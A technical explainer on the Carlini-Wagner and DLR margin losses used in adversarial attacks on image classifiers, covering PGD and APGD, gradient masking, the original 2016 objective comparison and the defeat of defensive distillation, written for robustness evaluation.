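# The Carlini-Wagner and DLR losses in adversarial attacks, and how they differ in practice

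## Logits, cross-entropy and gradient attacks

The Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss and the Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR) loss guide adversarial attacks on classifiers. An adversarial attack searches for a small change to an input, usually an image, that makes a trained network misclassify it. The loss is a number, computed from the network's output, that grows as the network gets closer to an error. Early attacks mostly used cross-entropy, which is also the usual training loss, but on some networks it gives the search no usable direction. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced the CW loss. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced the DLR loss and built it into AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks. The two formulas differ by a single divisor. Researchers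 judge defences by attacking them, so an attack that fails because of a poor loss makes a weak network look robust.

### Classifiers, adversarial examples and budgets

A classifier with K classes takes an input x and computes K raw scores z_1, ..., z_K, the logits. Its predicted class is the one with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1, which one can read as probabilities:

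p_i = e^{z_i} / (e^{z_1} + ... + e^{z_K})

Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the logits alone determine the predicted class. Below, y is the true class, and the runner-up class is the wrong class with the largest logit at the current input.

An adversarial example is an input close to x that the network misclassifies. Two measures of closeness are most common in the literature. The l-infinity distance is the largest change to any pixel value, and the l2 distance is the Euclidean length of the whole change. The budget, ε, is the largest distance the attacker may use. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, common budgets are 8/255 for l-infinity, which lets each colour value change by up to 8 on its 0 to 255 scale, and 0.5 for l2. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an l2 distance of about 1.7, so an l2 attacker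 with a budget of 0.5 must either change each value less or change fewer of them. Carlini and Wagner concede that no such distance perfectly measures what people see as similar.

An untargeted attack seeks any wrong class, while a targeted attack seeks one the attacker chose beforehand. Targeted attacks are harder, and their success is sometimes more informative. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used targeted attacks on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, because mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman is not a very meaningful error. An attacker who wants any error can still run a targeted attack toward each wrong class and keep the best result.

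Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after the attack. It is an upper bound on the network's true robustness, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. When two attacks on the same network under the same budget give different figures, the lower one comes from the stronger attack and is closer to the true value.

Attackers formulate the search for adversarial examples in two ways. In the smallest-perturbation form, which Carlini and Wagner used, the attacker looks for the nearest input that the network misclassifies. Misclassification is too irregular a constraint for standard optimisers to handle directly, so Carlini and Wagner instead minimised the size of the perturbation plus a constant c times a function of the logits that falls to zero or below when the attack succeeds. They searched over c to balance the two terms.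 In the fixed-budget form, the attacker maximises a loss over the inputs within distance ε of the original, and any error there counts as a success. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this form the inner problem of adversarial training, in which the network learns from the worst perturbations that the attack can find. An exact solution to the first form would give the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and so show whether one exists within any given ε, but real attacks solve neither form exactly. The distance that an attack finds is only an upper bound on the smallest one, so an image for which it finds nothing nearer than 10/255 may still have an adversarial example within 8/255.

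### Why attackers use a surrogate loss

An attacker wants the network to make an error. The zero-one loss equals 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, but almost every small change to the image leaves it unchanged. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, which gives a gradient method no direction to follow. Attackers instead use a surrogate loss, a function that changes gradually with the logits and tends to rise as the image gets closer to causing an error.

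Maximising a surrogate loss such as cross-entropy can miss an adversarial example within the budget. Suppose there are three classes, with the true class listed first, and the attacker can reach two points. The logits are (2, 1.9, 1.9) at the first point, which the network classifies correctly, and (2, 2.1, −5) at the second, which it misclassifies. Cross-entropy is 1.03 at the first point and 0.74 at the second, so an attacker who maximises it chooses the first. The CW loss, which is the largest wrong logit minus the true one, is −0.1 at the first point and 0.1 at the second, so maximising it finds the adversarial example. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey et al., 2023) gives the general argument that cross-entropy is an upper bound on the classification error, so increasing it need not increase the error. A thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep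 Learning* (2025), gives an example with a three-class linear classifier and a budget of 0.8, where the perturbation that exactly maximises cross-entropy leaves the predicted class unchanged, although another perturbation of the same size changes it.

Margin losses such as CW and DLR, which use the difference between the true logit and a wrong one, do not have this defect for a single input, because their sign gives the decision. They have a related defect when used to compare networks. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) proved in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* that ranking networks by worst-case loss is guaranteed to agree with ranking them by robust accuracy only if the loss is the zero-one loss, up to a positive factor and a constant for each class. Cross-entropy, CW and DLR do not meet this condition, because their values vary even among correctly classified inputs. Since the proof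 covers every conceivable scoring function, it shows that the rankings can disagree, not that they often do. The paper also presents pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks that cross-entropy and classification error rank in opposite order. Attackers should therefore report how many errors they cause, not the value of the surrogate loss they maximise.

### PGD, the sign step and APGD

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard method for the fixed-budget form. Despite its name, the attacker climbs the loss. With step size η, the update under an l-infinity budget is

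x_{k+1} = P( x_k + η · sign(∇L(x_k)) )

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and P is the projection, which moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest edge of that range. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient by +1, −1 or 0, so every pixel with a non-zero entry moves by the full η, however sensitive the loss is to it. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, takes a single such step of size ε from the original image. For l2 budgets, attacks usually divide the gradient by its length instead of taking signs.

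Both rules discard the length of the gradient. Multiplying the loss by a positive constant changes that length but not the signs of the gradient's entries, so PGD visits exactly the same points. The exception is when gradient entries underflow, meaning they are so small that the computer stores them as zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the corresponding pixels do not move.

Mądry and colleagues started PGD from many random points in the permitted set. The cross-entropy loss rose quickly, levelled off after a few iterations and ended at much the same value each time, even across 100,000 restarts on a single image. They conjectured that no other attack using gradients alone would find much better maxima. Their evidence was the loss values they measured on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, and the three-class example shows that a high loss is not the same as a successful attack. Croce and Hein later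 gave the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss as two reasons why PGD can fail and overstate robustness.

Their Auto-PGD (APGD) attack adjusts the step size automatically, so the attacker chooses only the number of iterations. Each iteration computes an ordinary PGD step from the current point, adds 0.75 of that step to 0.25 of the previous move (the momentum term), and projects again. The first step size is 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole permitted range of a pixel. The step size can be halved only at fixed checkpoints, which are iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 in a run of 100. It is halved if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After a halving, the search returns to the best point found so far. All these decisions depend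 only on comparisons between loss values, so multiplying the loss by a positive constant does not change them either.

### The cross-entropy gradient and the two margin losses

By the chain rule, the gradient of any loss computed from the logits is a weighted sum of the K logit gradients ∇z_1, ..., ∇z_K. These gradients depend on the network and the input, so the choice of loss affects only the weights.

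Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the softmax probability of the true class:

CE(x, y) = −log p_y = −z_y + log(e^{z_1} + ... + e^{z_K})

∇CE(x, y) = (p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇z_i

The true class has the weight p_y − 1, which is negative, and each wrong class has its own probability p_i as its weight. A step along this gradient lowers the true logit and raises the wrong ones, the likeliest most of all. For logits of (5, 3, 1), with the true class first, the weights are −0.133, 0.117 and 0.016. They always sum to zero, which allows a regrouping that Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, use in their study of rounding errors:

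∇CE(x, y) = Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇(z_i − z_y)

With only two classes, both cross-entropy and the CW loss depend on the single logit difference z_i − z_y. The cross-entropy gradient is then the CW gradient times a positive number, so the two losses give identical sign steps in exact arithmetic. With more classes, the cross-entropy gradient also includes terms for wrong classes other than the highest-scoring one.

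As the network becomes more confident, p_y approaches 1 and every other p_i approaches 0, so all the weights shrink and the whole gradient shrinks with them. In exact arithmetic, the sign step would undo this shrinkage. In single precision, which most networks use, p_y rounds to exactly 1 once the runner-up logit trails the true logit by about 17, and the true logit's term drops out of the gradient. The runner-up's probability rounds to 0 when the gap reaches somewhere between 87 and 104, depending on how the hardware treats the smallest numbers, and the whole gradient is then zero. These thresholds follow from the number format alone, and multiplication by small logit gradients can make the gradient vanish sooner. Yu and colleagues, who propose a competing loss, attribute the failures of cross-entropy attacks to both rounding and underflow.

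The two margin losses avoid the exponentials. Writing z_(1) for the largest logit and z_(3) for the third-largest,

CW(x, y) = max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y

DLR(x, y) = (max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

Both losses are positive when the network is wrong and negative when it is right. The divisor in DLR changes with the input, so DLR is not a constant multiple of CW, and its sign steps can differ from CW's. DLR also requires at least three classes. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacks networks with only two classes, marked and unmarked ballot ovals, so it drops the divisor, leaving the CW loss.

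Croce and Hein designed DLR around two kinds of invariance. A loss is shift-invariant if adding the same number to every logit leaves it unchanged, and scale-invariant if multiplying every logit by the same positive number does. Neither operation ever alters which logit is largest, so neither alters the classifier's decisions. The logits (5, 3, 1) show how the losses respond:

| Logits, true class first | CE | CW | DLR |
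|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1 | 0.143 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 12, 10, 8 (shifted by 7) | 0.143 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 50, 30, 10 (multiplied by 10) | 0.000000002 | −20 | −0.5 |

All three networks make the same decision with the same relative margin. Rescaling only multiplies the CW loss by ten, and this factor does not change a sign step unless it is extreme enough to cause underflow or overflow. With cross-entropy, the same rescaling reduces the weight on the true class to zero in single precision.

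### Gradient masking

A model exhibits gradient masking when adversarial examples exist but its gradients are useless for finding them. The term goes back to *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), which applied it to defences that leave a model without useful gradients. The paper showed that an attacker can get round these defences by attacking a substitute network and using the resulting adversarial examples on the original model. According to *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018), a gradient may be useless because it is too small, is too noisy or points in the wrong direction, and a defender may cause masking unintentionally. Masking can also occur without any defence, as in the ballot networks, which had zero cross-entropy gradients after ordinary training.

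Gradient masking was common among published defences. Of nine defences from a single conference in 2018, Athalye and colleagues found that seven relied on it, and they broke six of these completely and one partially. They also listed signs that suggest masking, such as a single large step beating many small ones, an attack without access to gradients beating one with access, or random sampling finding adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. The attack's success rate should also rise with the perturbation budget and reach 100% when the budget is unlimited, because an attacker who can change the image at will can always produce an error.

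Switching to a different loss changes only the weights on the logit gradients, so it can help when the softmax has driven those weights to zero, but not when the logit gradients themselves are misleading. Croce and Hein found this second problem in a defence whose logits jump abruptly as the input changes. Their gradient attacks overestimated its robustness with both cross-entropy and DLR, and a random search that uses no gradients did better than either.

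## Seven objectives compared in 2016: the origin of the Carlini-Wagner loss

The CW loss comes from a comparison that Carlini and Wagner ran on undefended networks. They wanted to find the nearest image that a network assigns to a chosen target class t. They tried seven functions of the network's output in place of the misclassification constraint. The best-performing function is a difference of two logits, and later attacks use its untargeted form as the CW loss.

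### The problem and the candidates

The attack looks for the change δ that solves

minimise D(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

Here D is the distance between the two images, c is a positive constant and f is the objective under test. Carlini and Wagner required f to be at most 0 exactly when the network classifies the changed image as t. In the table below, CE_t is the cross-entropy toward the target, −log p_t. The notation (e)^+ means the larger of e and 0, and softplus(e) = log(1 + exp(e)) is a smooth version of it.

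| Name | Formula as printed | Computed from |
|---|---|---|
| f1 | −CE_t + 1 | probabilities |
| f2 | (max_{i≠t} p_i − p_t)^+ | probabilities |
| f3 | softplus(max_{i≠t} p_i − p_t) − log 2 | probabilities |
| f4 | (0.5 − p_t)^+ | probabilities |
| f5 | −log(2p_t − 2) | probabilities |
| f6 | (max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t)^+ | logits |
| f7 | softplus(max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t) − log 2 | logits |

The objectives f2 and f6 are zero whenever the target class t has the highest score. Their smooth versions, f3 and f7, subtract log 2 because that is the value of softplus at a tie. Strictly, f4 meets the requirement in one direction only. A target probability of at least 0.5 guarantees the prediction t, but with ten classes the model can predict t at a much lower probability.

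Two of the formulas appear to contain sign errors. Minimising f1 as printed would raise the cross-entropy for the target class and so make that class less likely. In f5, the quantity 2p_t − 2 is never positive, so its logarithm is undefined. Carlini and Wagner probably introduced these errors when they adapted the formulas from an earlier draft, in which the attacker sought any misclassification rather than a target class. The draft applied the same f1 formula to the true class, where the minus sign is correct because the attacker wants that class to become less likely. The draft's f5 was −log(2 − 2p_y), which is also correct.

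The simplest corrections are CE_t − 1 for f1 and −log(2p_t) for f5. They cannot be checked against the released code, because *l2_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016) and *l0_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016) implement only the logit difference of f6. Since −log(2p_t) equals CE_t − log 2, the corrected f1 and f5 differ only by a constant and have identical gradients, yet the experiment gave them clearly different results. At least one of them must have been run in a different form from its correction, so the figures for f1 are weaker evidence about cross-entropy than they appear.

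### The test and its results

Carlini and Wagner tested the objectives on 1,000 random instances. They used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, but published only the MNIST figures because the objectives ranked in the same order on both. For each instance, they tried 20 values of c by binary search. For each value, they ran 10,000 iterations of Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each variable, for a total of 200,000 gradient steps per image and target. Ordinary gradient descent, with or without momentum, gave solutions of the same quality but took longer.

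They also compared three ways of keeping the pixels valid. Projected descent projects the image after every step, as PGD does, which interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Clipped descent leaves the variable alone and clips the image only inside f. A pixel that has gone far out of range then has a zero derivative, so the optimiser cannot tell that bringing it back would help. The third method is a change of variables, in which the attacker optimises over a new variable w:

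x_i + δ_i = ½ (tanh(w_i) + 1)

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every value of w gives a valid pixel, and any optimiser can run without a constraint.

The table gives the mean l2 distortion, with the success rate in brackets. The target is a random wrong class in the average case, the easiest wrong class for each image in the best case, and the hardest in the worst case. The first three numeric columns use the change of variables.

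| Objective | Best case | Average case | Worst case | Average case, projected descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 (cross-entropy) | 2.46 (100%) | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) |
| f2 | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| f3 | 4.54 (77%) | 3.47 (44%) | 3.09 (17%) | 15.84 (74%) |
| f4 | 5.01 (86%) | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) | 7.60 (71%) |
| f5 | 1.97 (100%) | 3.58 (100%) | 6.42 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) |
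| f6 | 1.94 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) | 3.41 (100%) |
| f7 | 1.96 (100%) | 3.53 (100%) | 6.20 (100%) | 3.43 (100%) |

With the change of variables, f6 found the closest adversarial examples in all three cases. Cross-entropy also succeeded every time, but its examples were 25% farther away in the average case. The means for f2, f3 and f4 cover only successful attacks, which were presumably the easier ones, so f2 can have a smaller mean than f6 while failing on more than half of the instances.

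Carlini and Wagner nevertheless call cross-entropy the worst-performing objective. This is true of the average-case column with the change of variables, judged by mean distortion alone. An attacker who needs an adversarial example for every image would be much worse off with f2, f3 or f4. The same sentence appeared in the earlier draft, where cross-entropy had the largest mean distortion under all three pixel methods and f2, f3 and f4 also failed on many images.

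The objective f5 is computed from a probability, yet its average distortion is only 3% larger than that of f6, which is computed from logits. In its corrected form, f5 takes the logarithm of that probability, which undoes the exponential in the softmax and returns the loss to the scale of the logits. The objectives that failed, f2, f3 and f4, use the probabilities without a logarithm.

### Why a single constant can fail

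If the constant c is 0, the image does not move. If c is very large, the first steps follow the direction that reduces f fastest, regardless of distance, and the search may settle on an adversarial example farther away than necessary. Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest c that produces a success usually works best. With f6 on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded for c below 0.1 and always succeeded for c above 1, though the distance grew as c increased. In 70% of cases, the smallest successful c gave a distortion within 5% of the best achievable with any c, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%.

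One constant can work throughout the search only if the two terms keep roughly the same relative weight from the original image to the adversarial one. Carlini and Wagner checked this on the first 1,000 test images of each dataset by moving in a straight line from each original image to its adversarial example. The target's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9, so its probability followed an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. They report an average gradient of about 2^−20 at the original image and 2^−1 at the closest adversarial example, which is about 500,000 times larger. A constant large enough to start the search is therefore far too large once the gradient has grown. For f4, the average chosen constant was 10^6.

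They offer this as the reason why both f1 and f4 do badly, and they attach the two gradient figures to f1. Their argument assumes, however, that the gradient of f1 is the same as that of the target's probability. That holds for f4, apart from the sign, but not for cross-entropy toward a target. With two classes, the gradient of each objective is a weight times the gradient of z_y − z_t, the true class's lead over the target, and the formulas give these weights:

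| Lead of the true class | f4 | Cross-entropy toward the target | f6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.0000008 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.0009 | 0.999 | 1 |
| just above 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

A lead of 14 corresponds to a target probability of about 2^−20, so the published figures match f4 well. The weight for targeted cross-entropy starts at 1 and falls only to 1/2 by the boundary. Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020) give the general version of this result in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*. When the network is confident in some other class, the gradient of targeted cross-entropy is approximately the difference between that class's logit gradient and the target's, and it vanishes only once the network is confident in the target.

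The explanation does fit untargeted cross-entropy, whose gradient vanishes when the network is confident in the true class. This loss was f1 in the earlier draft, where its mean distortion was 2.03 against 1.11 for f6 with the change of variables. The draft attributes the gap to a different cause: the logarithm of the true class's probability has no lower limit, so the optimiser can keep reducing it after the misclassification by moving farther from the original image, producing examples that are "very strong, but very distant". Both mechanisms can operate in the untargeted attack, but neither fully explains the 25% in the targeted comparison if f1 there was ordinary targeted cross-entropy.

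### The clamp and the confidence parameter

For the final l2 attack, Carlini and Wagner minimised the squared l2 distance plus c times a slightly modified f6:

f(x') = max( max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t, −κ )

The outer maximum clamps f, so with κ = 0, f stops falling as soon as the target class scores highest. From then on only the distance term has a gradient, so the optimiser moves the image back toward the original, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains. If the image crosses back over the boundary, f becomes positive again and its gradient moves the image toward the target class.

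The clamp makes the attack less sensitive to the choice of c, as a one-dimensional example with two classes shows. Suppose the true class's logit leads by 10 at the original image and the lead falls by 1 for every unit of distance, so the boundary lies at distance 10. If the other term is the squared distance, the clamped objective has its minimum exactly at 10 for every c from 20 upward. Targeted cross-entropy has its minimum at 10 only for c = 40, and at c = 200 it lies at about 12. A perfect search over c would bring both objectives to the same point here, so any difference between them on a real network has to come from an imperfect search, curvature in the logits or the other classes.

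The parameter κ sets how far the target must lead before the clamp takes effect. With a lead of κ in logits, the network assigns the target a probability at least e^κ times that of any other class, which for κ = 20 is a factor of about 500 million. At κ = 0 the result is barely across the boundary, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) warns that a slight change may return it to its original class. A larger κ makes the misclassification more secure but requires a larger perturbation. Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 to find the smallest perturbations. Because κ is measured in logits, a given value is easier to reach on a network whose logits are generally larger.

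Carlini's code implements this objective as max(0, max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t + κ), which is the formula above plus the constant κ, so the gradients are the same. The code starts with c = 0.001, multiplies it by ten until the attack succeeds and then bisects, trying nine values of c by default. The network must output logits. Carlini (2016), in *nn robust attacks*, tells users to leave out the softmax, and the l0 code stops with an error if the outputs lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. If the network output probabilities instead, the attacker would unknowingly be running f2, which failed on 56% of instances in the average case.

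### From the targeted objective to the CW loss used with PGD

The untargeted form follows by exchanging the roles of the classes. Instead of raising a target above every other class, the attacker lowers the true class below the best of the others. The objective to minimise becomes

max( z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i, −κ )

This is the untargeted branch in Carlini's code, again up to the constant κ. PGD works with a fixed budget and has no distance term, so there is nothing to gain by stopping at the boundary. Letting κ grow without limit removes the clamp and leaves z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i. PGD maximises its loss, so the sign changes, which gives

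CW(x, y) = max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y

This loss is zero at an exact tie, which Le and colleagues count as an error. Keeping the clamp with κ = 0 would hardly change the error count, because the gradient would become zero only after the attack had succeeded, and PGD would then stay at the adversarial example it had found.

The targeted and untargeted forms can lead in different directions. The gradient of the targeted objective is ∇z_j − ∇z_t, where t is the target and j is the highest-scoring other class. At the start, j is the true class. The untargeted gradient is the runner-up's logit gradient minus the true class's, and the runner-up may change during the attack. If a three-class network gives logits of (5, 3, 1), with the true class first, an untargeted attack always starts by raising the second class's logit, while a targeted attack may aim at the third class.

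The PGD version keeps the logit difference from 2016. The results of the seven-way comparison do not necessarily apply to PGD, because much of the trouble with f4 came from having to balance its gradient against the distance, which PGD does not do.

### Distances on undefended networks

Carlini and Wagner then compared their finished attacks with earlier ones on undefended MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. The MNIST network had an accuracy of 99.5% and the CIFAR-10 network 80%. For ImageNet they used the pretrained Inception v3 network and 1,000 images it classified correctly. Their attacks succeeded on every image in every setting. The table gives mean distances with pixel values between 0 and 1, and a success rate only where it was below 100%.

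| Setting | Carlini and Wagner | Earlier attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l2, easiest target | 1.36 | DeepFool: 2.11 |
| CIFAR-10, l2, easiest target | 0.17 | DeepFool: 0.85 |
| ImageNet, l2, untargeted | 0.32 | DeepFool: 0.91 |
| MNIST, l-infinity, random target | 0.16 | Iterative gradient sign: 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, random target | 0.013 | Iterative gradient sign: 0.014 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, random target | 0.006 | Iterative gradient sign: 0.01 (99%) |
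| ImageNet, l-infinity, least likely class | 0.01 | Iterative gradient sign: 0.03 (98%) |

DeepFool is an untargeted attack that treats the network as linear, steps toward the nearest class boundary and repeats. Iterative gradient sign takes repeated sign steps on cross-entropy, much like PGD. The single-step fast gradient sign method did far worse with random targets, succeeding on 42% of MNIST images, 51% of CIFAR-10 images and 2% of ImageNet images. Carlini and Wagner state that their attacks found closer adversarial examples under each distance metric on all three datasets. Their table has one exception, the easiest target on CIFAR-10, where iterative gradient sign needed an l-infinity distance of 0.0078 and their attack needed 0.0092.

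The choice of target had a large effect. On ImageNet, the CW l2 attack needed a distance of 0.32 to cause any error, 0.96 to reach a random target and 2.22 to reach the least likely class. Under l-infinity, a distance of 0.004, about one step on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, was enough to cause any error. Both gradient sign attacks needed the same distance, so the CW attack had no measurable advantage on this task, the easiest of the three.

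These comparisons are weaker evidence about the loss than the seven-way test, because the attacks also differ in optimiser, step rule and amount of search. Iterative gradient sign with cross-entropy came within 10% of the CW attack on CIFAR-10 with random targets under l-infinity, although the two attacks have little in common. The CW attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier l2 and l-infinity attacks, and about 10 times slower than iterative gradient sign.

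The seven-way comparison gives f6 a mean distortion of 3.47 on MNIST with random targets, about twice the finished l2 attack's mean of 1.76, although both use the same objective. The earlier table may list squared distances, since Carlini's code works with them and the square of 1.76 is 3.1. If it does, the 25% disadvantage of cross-entropy is only about 12% in actual distance.

### Later findings on undefended networks

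Ozbulak and colleagues provide the clearest later evidence against a general advantage for the CW loss. They made 1,000 targeted adversarial examples with each of four losses on an undefended ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network. In one experiment they multiplied every gradient by the same constant, as attackers commonly do. In the other they rescaled each step so that the absolute pixel changes added up to the same total. The table shows the mean number of iterations before the network predicted the target class.

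| Loss | Same multiplier | Same step size |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 114 | 55 |
| Sign of the cross-entropy gradient | 80 | 116 |
| Target logit alone | 134 | 80 |
| CW-type loss, κ = 20 | 126 | 95 |

With steps of equal size, cross-entropy was the fastest of the four and needed the smallest total l2 perturbation. The sign gradient looked fast only because taking signs makes every step larger. The number of iterations varied widely across examples, with standard deviations of 28 for cross-entropy and 52 for the CW-type loss, but the difference in means is large for a sample of 1,000 examples.

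Ozbulak and colleagues attribute the speed of cross-entropy to its early gradient, which lowers the current class's logit and raises the target's at the same time. This explains why it was faster than the loss that uses the target logit alone, but not why it was faster than CW, because the targeted CW loss has the same two terms with the same weights when the network is confident in the current class. Their CW-type loss adjusted the two weights to enforce a lead of 20 logits, so its speed may differ from that of the plain logit difference. Once the network was confident in the target, the cross-entropy gradient faded and the attack could not push the logits much further, a limit that the logit losses lacked. This matters if an attacker wants a strongly misclassified image, but not if they only count errors.

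The result reverses the order that Carlini and Wagner found, but the two experiments used different search methods as well as different networks. Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest perturbation with a distance term and a tuned constant, while Ozbulak and colleagues moved in equal steps until the prediction changed. For undefended networks, then, which loss works better depends on the search method.

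Most of the CW attack's running time also goes to that search. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes the attack as the state of the art for small l2 perturbations but too slow for adversarial training, because it needs so many iterations. Ozbulak and colleagues measured 5.8 seconds for 250 iterations with the CW-type loss and 5.6 with cross-entropy, so the loss itself adds almost no time. The nine searches in Carlini's code, at 10,000 iterations each, take 900 times as many gradient steps as a 100-step run of APGD.

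Probability margins have since returned as well. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) proposes the largest wrong probability minus the true one as a stronger attack loss than the logit margin. This is in effect the untargeted f2 without its clamp. Writing m for the runner-up and CE_m for the cross-entropy toward it, the gradient is

∇(p_m − p_y) = p_y ∇CE_y − p_m ∇CE_m

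so the loss combines an untargeted and a targeted cross-entropy, and through the softmax it takes every logit into account. The paper credits this combination for the loss's strength. The failure of f2 in 2016 does not contradict the claim, because f2 had to compete with a distance term while its gradient was tiny, and an attack with sign steps does not have that problem. It can still lose the gradient to underflow on a very confident network. The logit margin is steadier in this respect. On one defended network, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) found that the size of the cross-entropy gradient varied by several orders of magnitude, against at most about one for the margin loss.

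On a few undefended networks, the choice of loss determines whether the attack succeeds. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) describes attacks on ballot classifiers in which APGD with cross-entropy could not reduce the robust accuracy of one model, CaiT-C, to 0%, even after extensive tuning. The l-infinity budget was 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the entire image, so the remaining accuracy was due to a failure of the attack. The authors switched to the logit difference without a divisor, which is the CW loss, although they call it a modified DLR loss. The two-class networks in *Busting the Paper Ballot* needed the same change. Cross-entropy and CW give the same sign steps on two-class networks in exact arithmetic, so CW's advantage there comes from the computer's limited precision.

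## Defensive distillation: a network on which cross-entropy gives no gradient

Carlini and Wagner designed their attacks to test defensive distillation, a way of training a classifier that seemed to make it almost immune to adversarial examples. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) reported that distillation cut the success rate of a targeted attack from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. The CW attacks then succeeded on every image. Distillation had removed the gradient that earlier attacks used to find adversarial examples, but the examples still existed.

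### Training at one temperature and testing at another

Defensive distillation divides every logit by a constant T, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

p_i = e^{z_i/T} / (e^{z_1/T} + ... + e^{z_K/T})

A high temperature brings the probabilities closer together, and a low one pushes the largest toward 1. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, with the softmax at a high temperature such as 100.
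2. Run the teacher on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities as soft labels. A handwritten seven might get 80% for seven and 20% for one.
3. Train a second network of the same size on the soft labels, again at temperature 100.
4. Use the second network at temperature 1.

Papernot and colleagues expected the soft labels to make the network's output change less around each image. They found gradients up to 10^30 times smaller and took this as a sign of lower sensitivity.

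The change of temperature between steps 3 and 4 is a simpler explanation. During training the loss depends only on z/T, so the network has to learn logits about 100 times as large to reach the same probabilities at temperature 100 as an ordinary network reaches at temperature 1. Step 4 removes the divisor and leaves the large logits. Carlini and Wagner measured a mean L1 norm of the logits (the sum of their absolute values) of 5.8 without distillation and 482 with it. The standard deviations, 6.4 and 457, are about as large as the means, which would be odd for sums of ten logits but normal for individual logits, so the figures may describe the latter. In either case, the mean grew about 83-fold. Since e^−69 is about 10^−30, a gap of 69 between the top two logits is enough to shrink the runner-up's probability by the factor that Papernot and colleagues reported, without any smoothing.

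### How the gradient disappears

Suppose an ordinary three-class network gives the logits (8, 2, −1), with the true class first, and a distilled network gives 100 times these values. The table shows the weight that each loss puts on each logit gradient, computed in single precision at temperature 1.

| Network | Logits | Probabilities | CE weights | CW weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8, 2, −1 | 0.9974, 0.0025, 0.0001 | −0.0026, 0.0025, 0.0001 | −1, 1, 0 |
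| Distilled | 800, 200, −100 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | −1, 1, 0 |

In the distilled network the runner-up's probability is e^−600, or about 10^−261, which single precision stores as 0. The whole cross-entropy gradient becomes zero once the true class leads by roughly 100, and here it leads by 600, so PGD does not move. Double precision can represent 10^−261, but p_y still rounds to 1, so the gradient would include the runner-up's logit and omit the true class's. The CW loss gives the logits the same weights on both networks.

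This account holds for untargeted cross-entropy. The gradient toward a target class t does not fade while the network is confident in the true class, but it is lost if the code computes the softmax, rounds p_t to 0 and then takes the logarithm. Computing the logarithm of the softmax directly from the logits preserves it. Carlini and Wagner found that L-BFGS, an early targeted attack based on cross-entropy, stopped for lack of a gradient, which suggests that the code computed the softmax first. The same optimiser no longer failed once they gave it their logit difference. Because the search method stayed the same, this is the clearest evidence here that the loss caused the failure.

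### What the CW attacks achieved

Carlini and Wagner retrained the defence at temperature 100 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. All the earlier attacks failed, but their own three, one for each distance measure, succeeded on 100% of images. The table gives the mean distance for random target classes.

| Setting | Undistilled | Distilled | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 25% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 82% |
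| MNIST, l-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 13% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 0.013 | 0.023 | 77% |
| MNIST, pixels changed | 16 | 19 | 19% |
| CIFAR-10, pixels changed | 13 | 15 | 15% |

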